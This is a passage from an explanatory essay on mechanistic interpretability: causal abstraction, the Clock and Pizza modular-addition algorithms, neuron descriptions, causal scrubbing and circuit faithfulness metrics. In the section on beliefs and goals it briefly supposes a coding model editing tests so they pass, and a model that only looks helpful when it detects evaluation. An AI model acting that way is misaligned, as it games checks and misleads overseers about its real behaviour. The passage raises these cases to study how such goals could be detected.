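3. Pick a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 5, 6). Without any intervention, the outputs are 6 and 15.
4. Run the causal model on the base, but give s the value it has on the source, which is 4 + 5 = 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
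5. Run the network on the base, but replace the activations at L with those from its run on the source. See whether the output is 12.
6. Repeat with other pairs of inputs.

Step 5 is activation patching, which this literature calls an interchange intervention. Outputs that contradict the hypothesis are also informative. An output of 6 would suggest that L has no effect, and 15 that L carries information about all three numbers. The output would be 9 if L held only a (4 + 2 + 3) or only b (1 + 5 + 3). A different source, such as (4, 7, 6), separates these two cases from each other and from the hypothesis, because the hypothesis predicts 14, while a alone would give 9 and b alone 11.

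Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the causal model's:

accuracy = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps tested).

If a, b and c are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network. In practice researchers test a sample, and few scores are perfect. A lower score is hard to interpret without knowing what a wrong hypothesis would score. If L held only a, the network would still match the prediction whenever b was the same in both inputs, so the accuracy would be 10%. On a task with yes-or-no answers, a useless alignment can score around 50%.

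Trying every location is slow, and the rotated network shows that the right location may not be a set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore use gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activations under which the swaps have the predicted effects, a method they call distributed alignment search. One of their networks was given two pairs of objects and had to decide whether both pairs match or neither does, so the answer for two identical circles and two identical stars is yes. They found an alignment with 100% accuracy for the algorithm that first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers.

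They also got 100% with a language model that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by one word. The variable in the algorithm was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the activations at that location could be split into a separate representation of each word, so the model was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. The network that compared pairs of objects had no such split. So even a perfect score can leave open how to describe what is represented at L.

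### The non-linear representation dilemma

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables to be a rotation, and some networks seem to encode information in ways that no rotation would reveal. In one small recurrent network, a vector's direction stores which symbol appeared, and its length stores the symbol's position in the sequence. Such cases are a reason to consider allowing any reversible mapping.

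Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test then becomes almost empty. Given a network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task, there is a mapping under which the algorithm is a perfect causal abstraction of the network. The proof assumes that

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- different inputs always lead to different activations at every layer;
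- at every layer, some activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

This is plausible because a complicated enough mapping can perform the algorithm's computation itself. If every input produces distinct activations, the mapping can identify the input, calculate whatever the algorithm would have calculated, and put the result in the place reserved for it. After a swap, the reverse mapping can pick activations that lead to the required output. The network that adds three numbers would have one perfect mapping for the hypothesis that it computes a + b first and another for the hypothesis that it computes b + c first.

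The second assumption matters a lot here. A network that discarded a and b after adding them would violate it, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) would then produce the same activations. But Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks keep almost all the information in their inputs, and they prove that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all of it, if one ignores rounding.

They also show that such mappings can sometimes be learned. On the task with pairs of objects, accuracy with a flexible non-linear mapping was close to perfect in every layer, including the last, where a drop in accuracy with rotations might suggest that the intermediate answers are no longer stored. Accuracy with the non-linear mapping was above 80% even for a network with random weights. They then tested Pythia models on completing a sentence with the right name, using an algorithm whose one internal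 variable records the order of the names. The non-linear mapping reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. For the largest model, it was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. Accuracy with linear mappings rose roughly as the model's own performance did.

A linear mapping may miss information that the network encodes in some other way, while an unrestricted one will find almost anything. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise. They suspect that the linear results are closer to the truth here, because those results track what the model can do, but they say they can't justify this formally. Some years earlier, when it became clear that a powerful probe could learn a property itself, researchers had a similar argument about probes, which they never fully resolved.

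### Constraining the mapping

Around 1990, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem. They argued that if we allow any mapping from physical states to the states of a program, even a wall is running a word processor. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger argument of the same kind. They are willing to say that the network implements all of these algorithms, since each mapping provides a way to control the network's outputs. But they separate implementation from explanation, and most of these implementations explain very little because people almost never want to understand only the inputs they have already tried.

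On this view, a good explanation has to predict what the network will do on new inputs, which limits the choice of mapping. Suppose a child can do the task with pairs of shapes or faces. If the child really judges each pair and then compares the judgements, the child should also be able to do it with arrows pointing up and down. For a network, the new inputs have to produce the right values at the location where the algorithm's variable is supposed to be. This is unlikely if the mapping doesn't match how the network works. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear mappings helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as a question about prices that switches to Turkish lira.

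Sutter and colleagues' own results lend this some support. When they trained a non-linear mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, accuracy was low, apparently because the mapping had memorised facts about particular names. But the same kind of mapping worked on new sentences with familiar names, so a test on held-out data is not enough if the new data are too much like the old. Geiger, Harding and Icard also point to how hard the mappings were to learn, but this was true of only one of the three algorithms for the task with pairs of objects.

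Requiring linear mappings is a reasonable default, but it is an assumption about the network, not part of the definition of causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, and they expect the right restriction to depend on the kind of network and task. A researcher who reports 95% accuracy should at least say which mappings were allowed, and should decide this before seeing the score.

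Work in 2026 has made the restrictions more explicit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a single network can have several valid alignments with the same algorithm. Its definition of a representation allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, so a map can't amplify a faint signal.

A concept often occupies a block of several features, and two autoencoders might find the same block but use different coordinates inside it. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that reversible changes within each block, along with moving coordinates to new positions, preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks, as long as researchers keep track of which block belongs to which concept. Any other change of coordinates breaks at least one abstraction. For example, suppose we replace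 two binary variables x₁ and x₂ with y₁, which is 1 if they differ, and y₂ = x₂. No information is lost, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁ rather than setting y₁ to a fixed value, and recovering x₁ requires both new variables.

The theorem does not help choose between rival alignments, because it assumes one alignment and describes what would preserve it. It does suggest that a block is a better unit than a single feature. If seeds differ mainly in how they divide up a block, researchers who intervene on the whole block could still agree about its effects. So far, Zaghw and colleagues have shown this only in a small experiment with artificial data.

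### Beliefs and goals

We can also describe a network by what it believes and wants. Dennett defended such descriptions on the same grounds as descriptions in terms of gliders. The easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, and this works for someone who has never seen the code. "It is trying to get the tests to pass" is a short description of much of what a programming model does, and it lets us predict that the model might edit the tests if it can't fix the program. No other description of the model is as short or as easy to use without access to the weights.

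It makes sense to say a model has beliefs only if it can be wrong, and whether it can be wrong may depend on the choice between a simple and an exact description. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects correctly, except that it treats two particular shapes as identical. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that a more complicated algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly. Under that algorithm, treating the two shapes as identical is part of the procedure, so the network never makes a mistake. It misrepresents the shapes only under the simpler algorithm. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, either because it predicts more in the long run or because something in the larger system treats the exception as an error and tends to correct it. On this view, the exception is noise in a simpler pattern, like a flipped dot in Dennett's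 example.

Goals are harder to infer from behaviour because a model can be aware that it is being evaluated. "It wants to help its users" and "it wants to look helpful during tests" are both short descriptions, and both fit the model's behaviour in any test it recognises. But only the second requires the model to use information about whether it is being tested. Looking for that information in the activations means mapping part of the description onto them, and this mapping needs the same constraints as one for an algorithm.

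## Stating the explanation so that it could turn out false

Someone who believes "this neuron represents years" can explain away almost any result. If the neuron doesn't respond to "1987", they can say it represents only recent years. If it also responds to prices, they can say prices look like years. Ayonrinde and Jaburi took their falsifiability condition from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. An explanation of a network does this only if it specifies which parts of the network it is about, which inputs it covers, what will happen if someone changes those parts, and what result would show it to be wrong.

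Suppose the bank's engineer thinks that a certain direction in layer 7 stores the applicant's debt. To make this claim testable, the engineer could predict that, for all personal loans, copying the activation along this direction from an applicant who owes $10,000 less has the same effect on the decision as subtracting $10,000 from the debt on the form. The engineer could decide beforehand to give up the claim if the two edits lead to different decisions in more than 5% of cases. The engineer should count only applications where editing the form changes the decision, because otherwise a direction that did nothing would pass most of the time.

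### The algorithm of the clock-face network

The best-known claim of this kind is about the small transformer that learned clock-face addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers a and b modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It eventually got nearly all the others right. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer c, and its answer is the one with the highest logit.

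The algorithm they attribute to it uses a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. For each frequency:

1. The embedding, a table in which the network looks up a list of numbers for each token, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the perceptron combine these into
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
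3. The output weights give each answer c the score
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The network then adds up the scores from all the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the right answer always has the highest score. With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and two wrong answers would score 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

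Finding repeating patterns in the network would not be enough to confirm this. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), which looks for the same algorithm in an image generator, points out that the network should also contain products of a term from a and a term from b. The algorithm has several consequences of this more specific kind:

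| Consequence of the algorithm | What would count against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding needs only a few frequencies | Weight spread over many of the 56 possible frequencies | Six stand out, and later parts of the network mainly use five |
| Ten directions in the perceptron hold cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) for the five frequencies | Other functions of a and b along those directions | The predicted functions explain 93% to 98% of the variance |
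| The output depends on those ten directions and no others | Good performance without them, or bad performance with nothing else | Removing them raises the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than guessing; keeping only them halves the loss |
| The logits are a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) | Logits that differ between pairs with the same sum | The formula explains 95% of the variance, and using it in place of the logits lowers the loss |

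Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 perceptron neurons with simple formulas, each in a single frequency, which raised the loss by only 3%. The interventions are the strongest evidence because they show that the network depends on these directions and little else. The percentages are harder to judge without knowing what a different algorithm would have scored.

### A second algorithm in similar networks

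In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) soon provided a different algorithm for comparison. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one standard and one with its attention fixed so that it always weighted both numbers equally. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles and answered every question correctly. The standard kind seemed to use the algorithm above, which they call Clock, but the other used one they call Pizza.

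Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The line from the centre through this point depends only on a + b, so it identifies the answer. But the point's distance from the centre depends on a − b. Reading off the line takes only absolute values, which a perceptron can easily produce because |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero. Clock has to multiply, and attention can do that. The two algorithms give an answer c these scores at each frequency:

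Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

On an ordinary clock face, 4 + 4, 2 + 6 and 1 + 7 all make 8, and Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time. Pizza gives it scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The last score is 0 because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. A network using Pizza therefore needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one are closer together on another.

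Several tests follow from this. The right answer's logit should depend on a − b under Pizza but not under Clock. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means that a − b accounts for all the variation, and got 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one. Pizza also adds the two embeddings together first, so a small change to either should have the same effect on a logit. The average similarity of the two effects was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the standard one. When they kept only one of the fixed-attention network's circles, its accuracy was 33%, and it failed at particular values of a − b, as Pizza predicts.

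The percentages of variance explained are a weak test. If a network followed the Pizza formula exactly, the best-fitting Clock formula would still explain 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in its logits (the squared average of |cos θ| divided by the average of its square). In the fixed-attention network, Clock explained about 75% for each circle and Pizza 99%. A researcher who had never thought of Pizza could therefore have reported 75% as decent support for Clock. Nanda and colleagues found 95%, which is more than a pure Pizza network would allow, but a researcher can see this only after working out the alternative.

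Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one algorithm to the other by varying how much of the attention they left free, and some networks seemed to mix the two. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left mostly unexplained. "Transformers add by rotation" is therefore false as a general claim, even if it is true of the network Nanda and colleagues studied.

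### Attempts to unify them

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats Clock and Pizza as two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows down the answer, though only approximately, and the network combines these partial answers.

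This description is loose enough to fit almost anything, but McCracken and colleagues use it to calculate how many frequencies are enough. If a network's frequencies are random and equally weighted, four give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every other by a tenth of the maximum score when the modulus is 113. When the modulus is 12,769, which is 113 squared, eight are enough. They therefore expected the number of frequencies to grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and found that it did. Growth in proportion to the modulus would have counted against their explanation. They exclude networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding from the claim, because the number does grow in proportion to the modulus in those networks.

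Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. Clock predicts that, at the input to the first layer of perceptron neurons, all pairs with the same sum land on the same point of a circle, while Pizza predicts a filled disc. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own example of a Clock network and found a disc. Across hundreds of networks of each kind, the neurons of standard and fixed-attention transformers responded in very similar ways.

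This is good evidence against Clock as a description of that layer, but weaker evidence that the networks are the same throughout. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the test of whether changing either embedding has the same effect, they still found what they call in their table a "very strong difference" between the two kinds of transformer. They nevertheless conclude that the two are very close on every measure. Whether the transformers use the same algorithm depends on whether the algorithm has to specify how the logits vary with a − b.

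*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes narrower predictions. It studies a two-layer network that adds the two embeddings directly, as Pizza does, and proves that, under idealised conditions, the logits for a + b should have a peak at the right answer and smaller false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the correct peak is at 8, and the false peaks, half as high, are at 6 and 10. Under the Clock explanation, 6 and 10 would not stand out. The researchers also replaced the ReLU in the trained neurons with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, which is chance, with x or x³. On their account, the neurons' contributions combine so that the odd part of the function cancels out, which leaves nothing when the function is purely odd.

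Researchers also have to state whether an explanation is about the algorithm or the neurons that carry it out. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks that all used the same Fourier-based algorithm for addition. With a standard training method, the first layer had the equivalent of about 154 active neurons out of 256. When they adjusted the training so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, the layer had about 254. "The network adds angles" is true of both networks, but a claim that a third of the neurons do almost nothing would be true only of the first.

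### A sentence about a neuron

Most explanations of neurons are much less precise than a formula. Researchers usually name a neuron, like a sparse autoencoder feature, after what its most activating texts have in common, as in "this neuron fires on song titles". In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that this can mislead researchers studying BERT, a language model from Google, and called the problem an interpretability illusion. The sentences that most activated a neuron had an obvious theme in one collection of texts and a different but equally obvious theme in another. Each collection covered only a small part of English, and the neuron was responding to something more complicated than either theme. A description that named the collection it covered would have held up, but it would have claimed much less.

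In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the writing and scoring of such descriptions. GPT-4 read texts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a description. Then, given only the description and new texts, it guessed the neuron's activation on each token. The score was based on the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, so a perfect description would score 1. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in the perceptrons of GPT-2 XL. Most descriptions scored badly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

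Testing a description by using it to guess a neuron's activations was an advance, because the description could then turn out false. But the test uses the texts that activate the neuron most, plus random texts, which makes it easier to pass than it looks. Suppose a neuron responds only to the years 2000 to 2003, and GPT-4 describes it as responding to years. The texts with the highest activations will contain those four years, and most random texts will contain no years. The guesses will then match the real activations well, even though the description is wrong about 1987 and nearly every other year.

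Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues took the descriptions literally. A neuron described as firing on years should fire on all years and on nothing else, so they wrote test sentences to look for both kinds of error. They also swapped the neuron's activation between inputs to test whether the model's behaviour changed as the description suggested. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. The descriptions may still be useful for searching texts, but they are poor explanations of what the model does.

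Researchers have since applied similar tests to the features of sparse autoencoders. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced scores that take less compute. In one, a language model picks out which texts in a mixed set activate a feature. In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on a feature's effect on the output captured its causal role better than those based on the inputs that activate it, and that combining the two worked best. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend checking how many instances of a concept a feature misses, because a narrower feature can activate on some of them instead. For example, a feature for words that start with S might not activate on "short" because another feature already represents that word.

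### Causal scrubbing

A hypothesis about a whole circuit includes claims about many parts, and also the claim that everything it leaves out doesn't matter. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research published in 2022, tests all of these together. If a part of the network responds only to one property of the input, then replacing its activations with those from another input with the same property should make no difference.

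The network from the previous section adds three digits, a + b + c. The hypothesis is that one layer stores a + b at location L and c at location M, and that the rest of that layer is irrelevant.

1. Pick an input, say (1, 2, 3), for which the right output is 6.
2. Pick a random input with the same a + b, say (3, 0, 8), and copy its activations at L.
3. Pick a random input with the same c, say (7, 5, 3), and copy its activations at M.
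4. Fill the rest of the layer with activations from unrelated inputs.
5. Let the network finish its calculation, and record the loss.
6. Repeat for many inputs, and compare the average loss with that of the untouched network.

If the hypothesis also says how the network computes L, the same procedure applies one layer down. The part that supplies a to L gets its activations from any input with a = 3, and the part that supplies b gets them from any input with b = 0. In an interchange intervention, the researcher changes a variable and predicts a new output, whereas here every output should stay the same. If L stored only a, the network would have the wrong value of a and an unrelated value of b, and the loss would rise.

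A hypothesis can pass the test trivially. Suppose the hypothesis is that L responds to every detail of the input. The only acceptable replacement for (1, 2, 3) would then be (1, 2, 3) itself, so nothing would change and the hypothesis would pass perfectly. The hypothesis that L stores a + b allows 40 of the 1,000 possible inputs as replacements, which gives it many more chances to fail. Researchers should therefore report how much a hypothesis allowed them to swap, along with the loss. The average can also hide errors, since swaps that make some outputs worse may make others better.

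Scrubbing could also help to distinguish Clock from Pizza. Under Clock, the signal for a single frequency depends only on a + b, so on a 12-hour clock face we could replace the signal for 4 + 4 with the one for 1 + 7 without changing the output. Under Pizza, the same replacement would remove that frequency's contribution.

### Whether explanatory virtues can rank rivals

When two explanations have both survived their tests, we need some other reason to prefer one. *Evaluating Explanations* proposes a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. In its notation, E is the explanation, x_T the data used to build it, and x_I data that became available later. Four of the virtues are:

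- accuracy, P(x_T | E), the probability that the explanation gives to the data it was built on;
- precision, the expected value of log P(x_T | E) if the explanation is true, which is high when it allows only a few outcomes;
- fruitfulness, P(x_I | E), the probability it gives to the later data;
- hard-to-varyness, which an explanation has if no small edit increases log P(x_T | E) − k(E), where k(E) is its complexity.

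The last of these is meant to penalise explanations that people rescue by adding exceptions. Suppose we describe a neuron as firing on years, and assume that this description is right about each token with probability 0.9. It is wrong about one token, "1984". Changing the description to "years except 1984" corrects the mistake, which increases the log-probability by log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.2 bits. But specifying which of a hundred years to exclude takes 6.6 bits, so the exception isn't worth adding. If the neuron had ignored "1984" in three places, the exception would gain 9.5 bits and be worth adding.

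The answer depends on the 0.9, though, and "fires on years" doesn't come with a probability. At 0.999, correcting even one token gains 10 bits, and the exception is worth adding. The 6.6 bits also depend on the language in which we write descriptions. Someone with a short word for "years except 1984" would pay less. *Evaluating Explanations* acknowledges that the right measure of simplicity is an open question. In its case studies, it uses a rubric to rate whole methods, such as sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, and does not calculate these quantities for two rival explanations. (It is most hopeful about compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed bound on a network's accuracy.)

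The virtues can also favour different explanations. McCracken and colleagues' account covers more kinds of network than He and colleagues' does, and *Evaluating Explanations* counts unifying many observations as a virtue. He and colleagues' account is more precise, since it predicts where the false peaks will be and how high. The framework has no rule for weighing unification against precision.

Fruitfulness is easier to use because it requires new data, and rival explanations often predict different data. Clock and Pizza were equally accurate about the circular embeddings, but measuring how the logits varied with a − b distinguished them. Fruitfulness can also count in favour of an explanation that has no rival. Nanda and colleagues worked out their algorithm from a fully trained network, then used its five frequencies to examine earlier stages of training. They found that the network had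 begun to build the algorithm thousands of steps before its accuracy on new pairs jumped. But new data don't always show that one explanation is right and its rival wrong. Two papers gave contradictory accounts of networks that learned to combine permutations, and according to Lan and colleagues, a third found that both were partly right.

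## Testing the explanation by intervening on the network

An activation can match a concept perfectly and still have no effect on what the network does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a tiny network that takes a number x and returns it unchanged. Its three neurons compute

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x,

and its output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which always equals x. A probe could read x off the first neuron without error. But the output weight on that neuron is zero, so changing its value never changes the output. Only the third neuron passes x on.

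This is much harder to see from the weights of a large network. An activation in the bank's network might rise with an applicant's debt only because it tracks the number of credit cards, or it might track debt but not influence the decision. Researchers have to change an activation to find out whether the network uses it.

### Ablation, patching and isolation

Suppose the bank's engineer suspects that five parts of the network, called S, make it refuse applicants with large debts. Let M be the score for refusing minus the score for approving. Barez and colleagues give formulas for testing such a claim, and the invented numbers below show how the formulas work.

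1. Ablation tests whether S is necessary. The engineer replaces the activations of S with neutral values and runs the network on applicants with large debts.
 Necessity = 1 − (average M with S replaced) / (average M normally).
 If M falls from 4 to 1, necessity is 0.75.
2. Patching tests whether S carries the relevant information. The engineer takes an applicant with a small debt, for whom M is −3, and copies in the activations of S from a similar applicant with a large debt, for whom M is 4.
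 Recovery = (M after patching − M for the small debt) / (M for the large debt − M for the small debt).
 If M rises to 2.6, recovery is 5.6/7, or 0.8.
3. Isolation tests whether S is sufficient. The engineer leaves S alone and replaces everything else.
 Sufficiency = (average M with everything outside S replaced) / (average M normally).
 If M is 2.8, sufficiency is 0.7.
4. Repeating the ablation on other behaviours tests whether S is specific to this one.
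 Specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / (sum of |effects| on the target and the control behaviours).
 The effect on large debts was 3. If the effect is 1.5 on refusals for missed payments and 0.5 on refusals for short employment, specificity is 3/5, or 0.6.

Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the ablation and isolation tests with random sets of parts the same size as S, as a baseline for these numbers. If removing five random parts also gave a necessity of 0.75, the engineer would have learned nothing about S. Specificity also depends on how many controls the engineer includes. A set of parts that affected every behaviour equally would score 0.33 with two controls and 0.1 with nine.

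A set of parts can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. If either of two separate sets can produce a refusal, removing one changes little. A part can also be necessary without being sufficient, for example if it supplies a constant that every later layer relies on. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

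### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) measured how well GPT-2 small does this by subtracting the logit of the repeated name from the logit of the right one. The average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

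They looked for the circuit by working backwards from the output, using a method called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence like the one above, but took one attention head's activation from a version with three unrelated names. They sent this activation along a single route, such as straight to the output, and left the other routes unchanged. The heads that lowered the logit difference most when patched became candidates for the circuit, and the researchers then looked for earlier heads that influenced them.

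The algorithm they propose has three steps: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. They attribute it to 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes:

| Class of head | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
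| Induction | Use that copied information to signal the repetition in another way |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Bring the signal to the end of the sentence, so that the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the right name if the name movers are missing |

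Separate evidence supports some of these roles. When the researchers simulated a name mover head attending entirely to one name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They don't know why the negative name movers exist, but speculate that these heads make the model less confident, so that its mistakes add less to the training loss.

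Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole against three criteria. Let F(N) be the average logit difference for the full network. Let F(C) be the average when only the heads in the circuit C work normally and the other heads get their average activations over sentences with three unrelated names.

- Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(N). The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full network's performance.
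- Completeness requires the circuit and the network to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For any set K of heads in the circuit, F(C without K) should be close to F(N without K).
- Minimality requires every head in the circuit to make a difference once some other set of heads is missing. Every head did, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original 3.56.

The circuit did well on completeness when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when the researchers searched for the sets on which it would do worst, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full network's logit difference. They couldn't say what most of these sets had in common.

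The researchers also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, and it was about as faithful as the full one. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete, but measuring faithfulness alone would have given no reason to prefer the larger circuit. The 87% also leaves a lot unexplained, because the researchers never intervened on the perceptrons, and the model can't do the task when every perceptron after the first layer is removed.

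### How the score depends on the method

Another researcher could test the same circuit and get a very different number. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into such a test:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to replace a part's whole output or only its connections to particular later parts;
- which replacement values to use;
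- at which token positions to intervene;
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced connections, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, which means that the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does. This result is worrying because their test is the one that best matches the original hypothesis. The score fell when they intervened at every token position, or when they took replacement activations from a single sentence instead of an average over many. It rose when they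 averaged over more sentences.

A circuit's score even depends on whether we average over sentences before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The circuit scores 100% if we average first and 137.5% if we divide first. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they divided first. The middle half of the scores for individual sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many of the sentences it is supposed to explain.

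Researchers also have to choose how to measure the output. Lan and colleagues warn that using probabilities instead of logits can change which parts of a network seem most important.

Some of this variation arises because the tests measure different things. Setting the other heads to zero removes even the information that the next word should be a name. Setting them to their average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what varies between the sentences, such as which name appears twice. A circuit therefore only has to pick the right name to pass the second test, but to pass the first it must also determine that the next word is a name.

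Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a small transformer whose algorithm they knew, because a program had compiled it directly into the weights. The transformer computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero destroys the position information, so by this test the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing its activation with the one from another input changes nothing, so by this second test it doesn't belong. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model because researchers had scored them against the circuit defined by the first test, while the methods search for the one defined by the second. All three methods scored perfectly when compared with the second circuit.

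A faithfulness score means little without a description of the intervention used to measure it. When the hypothesis determines how to intervene, the test should follow it. For example, a test of a claim about connections should replace connections.

### Parts that compensate

Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. By the formula above, the necessity of these heads is about 0.05, even though they most directly raised the right name's score in the intact model. After the removal, other heads started to copy the name instead. The table lists the eight with the strongest effect as backup name movers. Before the removal, half of them had already behaved much like name movers, but one had attended mostly to the repeated name and copied that.

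Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused this. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't depend on any of them. But it can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. They also found that late perceptron layers lower the score of the top-scoring token. If these layers lower it less when its lead over other tokens is smaller, that would also hide part of an ablation's effect.

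So a low necessity score is poor evidence that a part is unused. Path patching straight to the output avoids this problem because later heads never receive the changed activation and so can't compensate for it. To learn how the model ordinarily arrives at "Mary", we want the direct effect of the name movers. An engineer who wants to stop a behaviour needs to know the total effect, which includes any compensation by other parts, and may have to remove the backups as well.

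### Interventions that open a dormant path

Patching can also make a part look important when the network doesn't ordinarily use it. In the tiny network from the start of this section, the neurons are at (1, 0, 1) on the input 1 and at (5, 0, 5) on the input 5. Suppose we patch from the second run into the first, but only along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. This adds 2 to each of them and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction stored x.

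But the first neuron has no effect on the output. The patch took a difference in that neuron's value and wrote half of it into the second neuron, which can affect the output but normally doesn't because it is zero for every input. No input therefore produces the activations (3, 2, 1).

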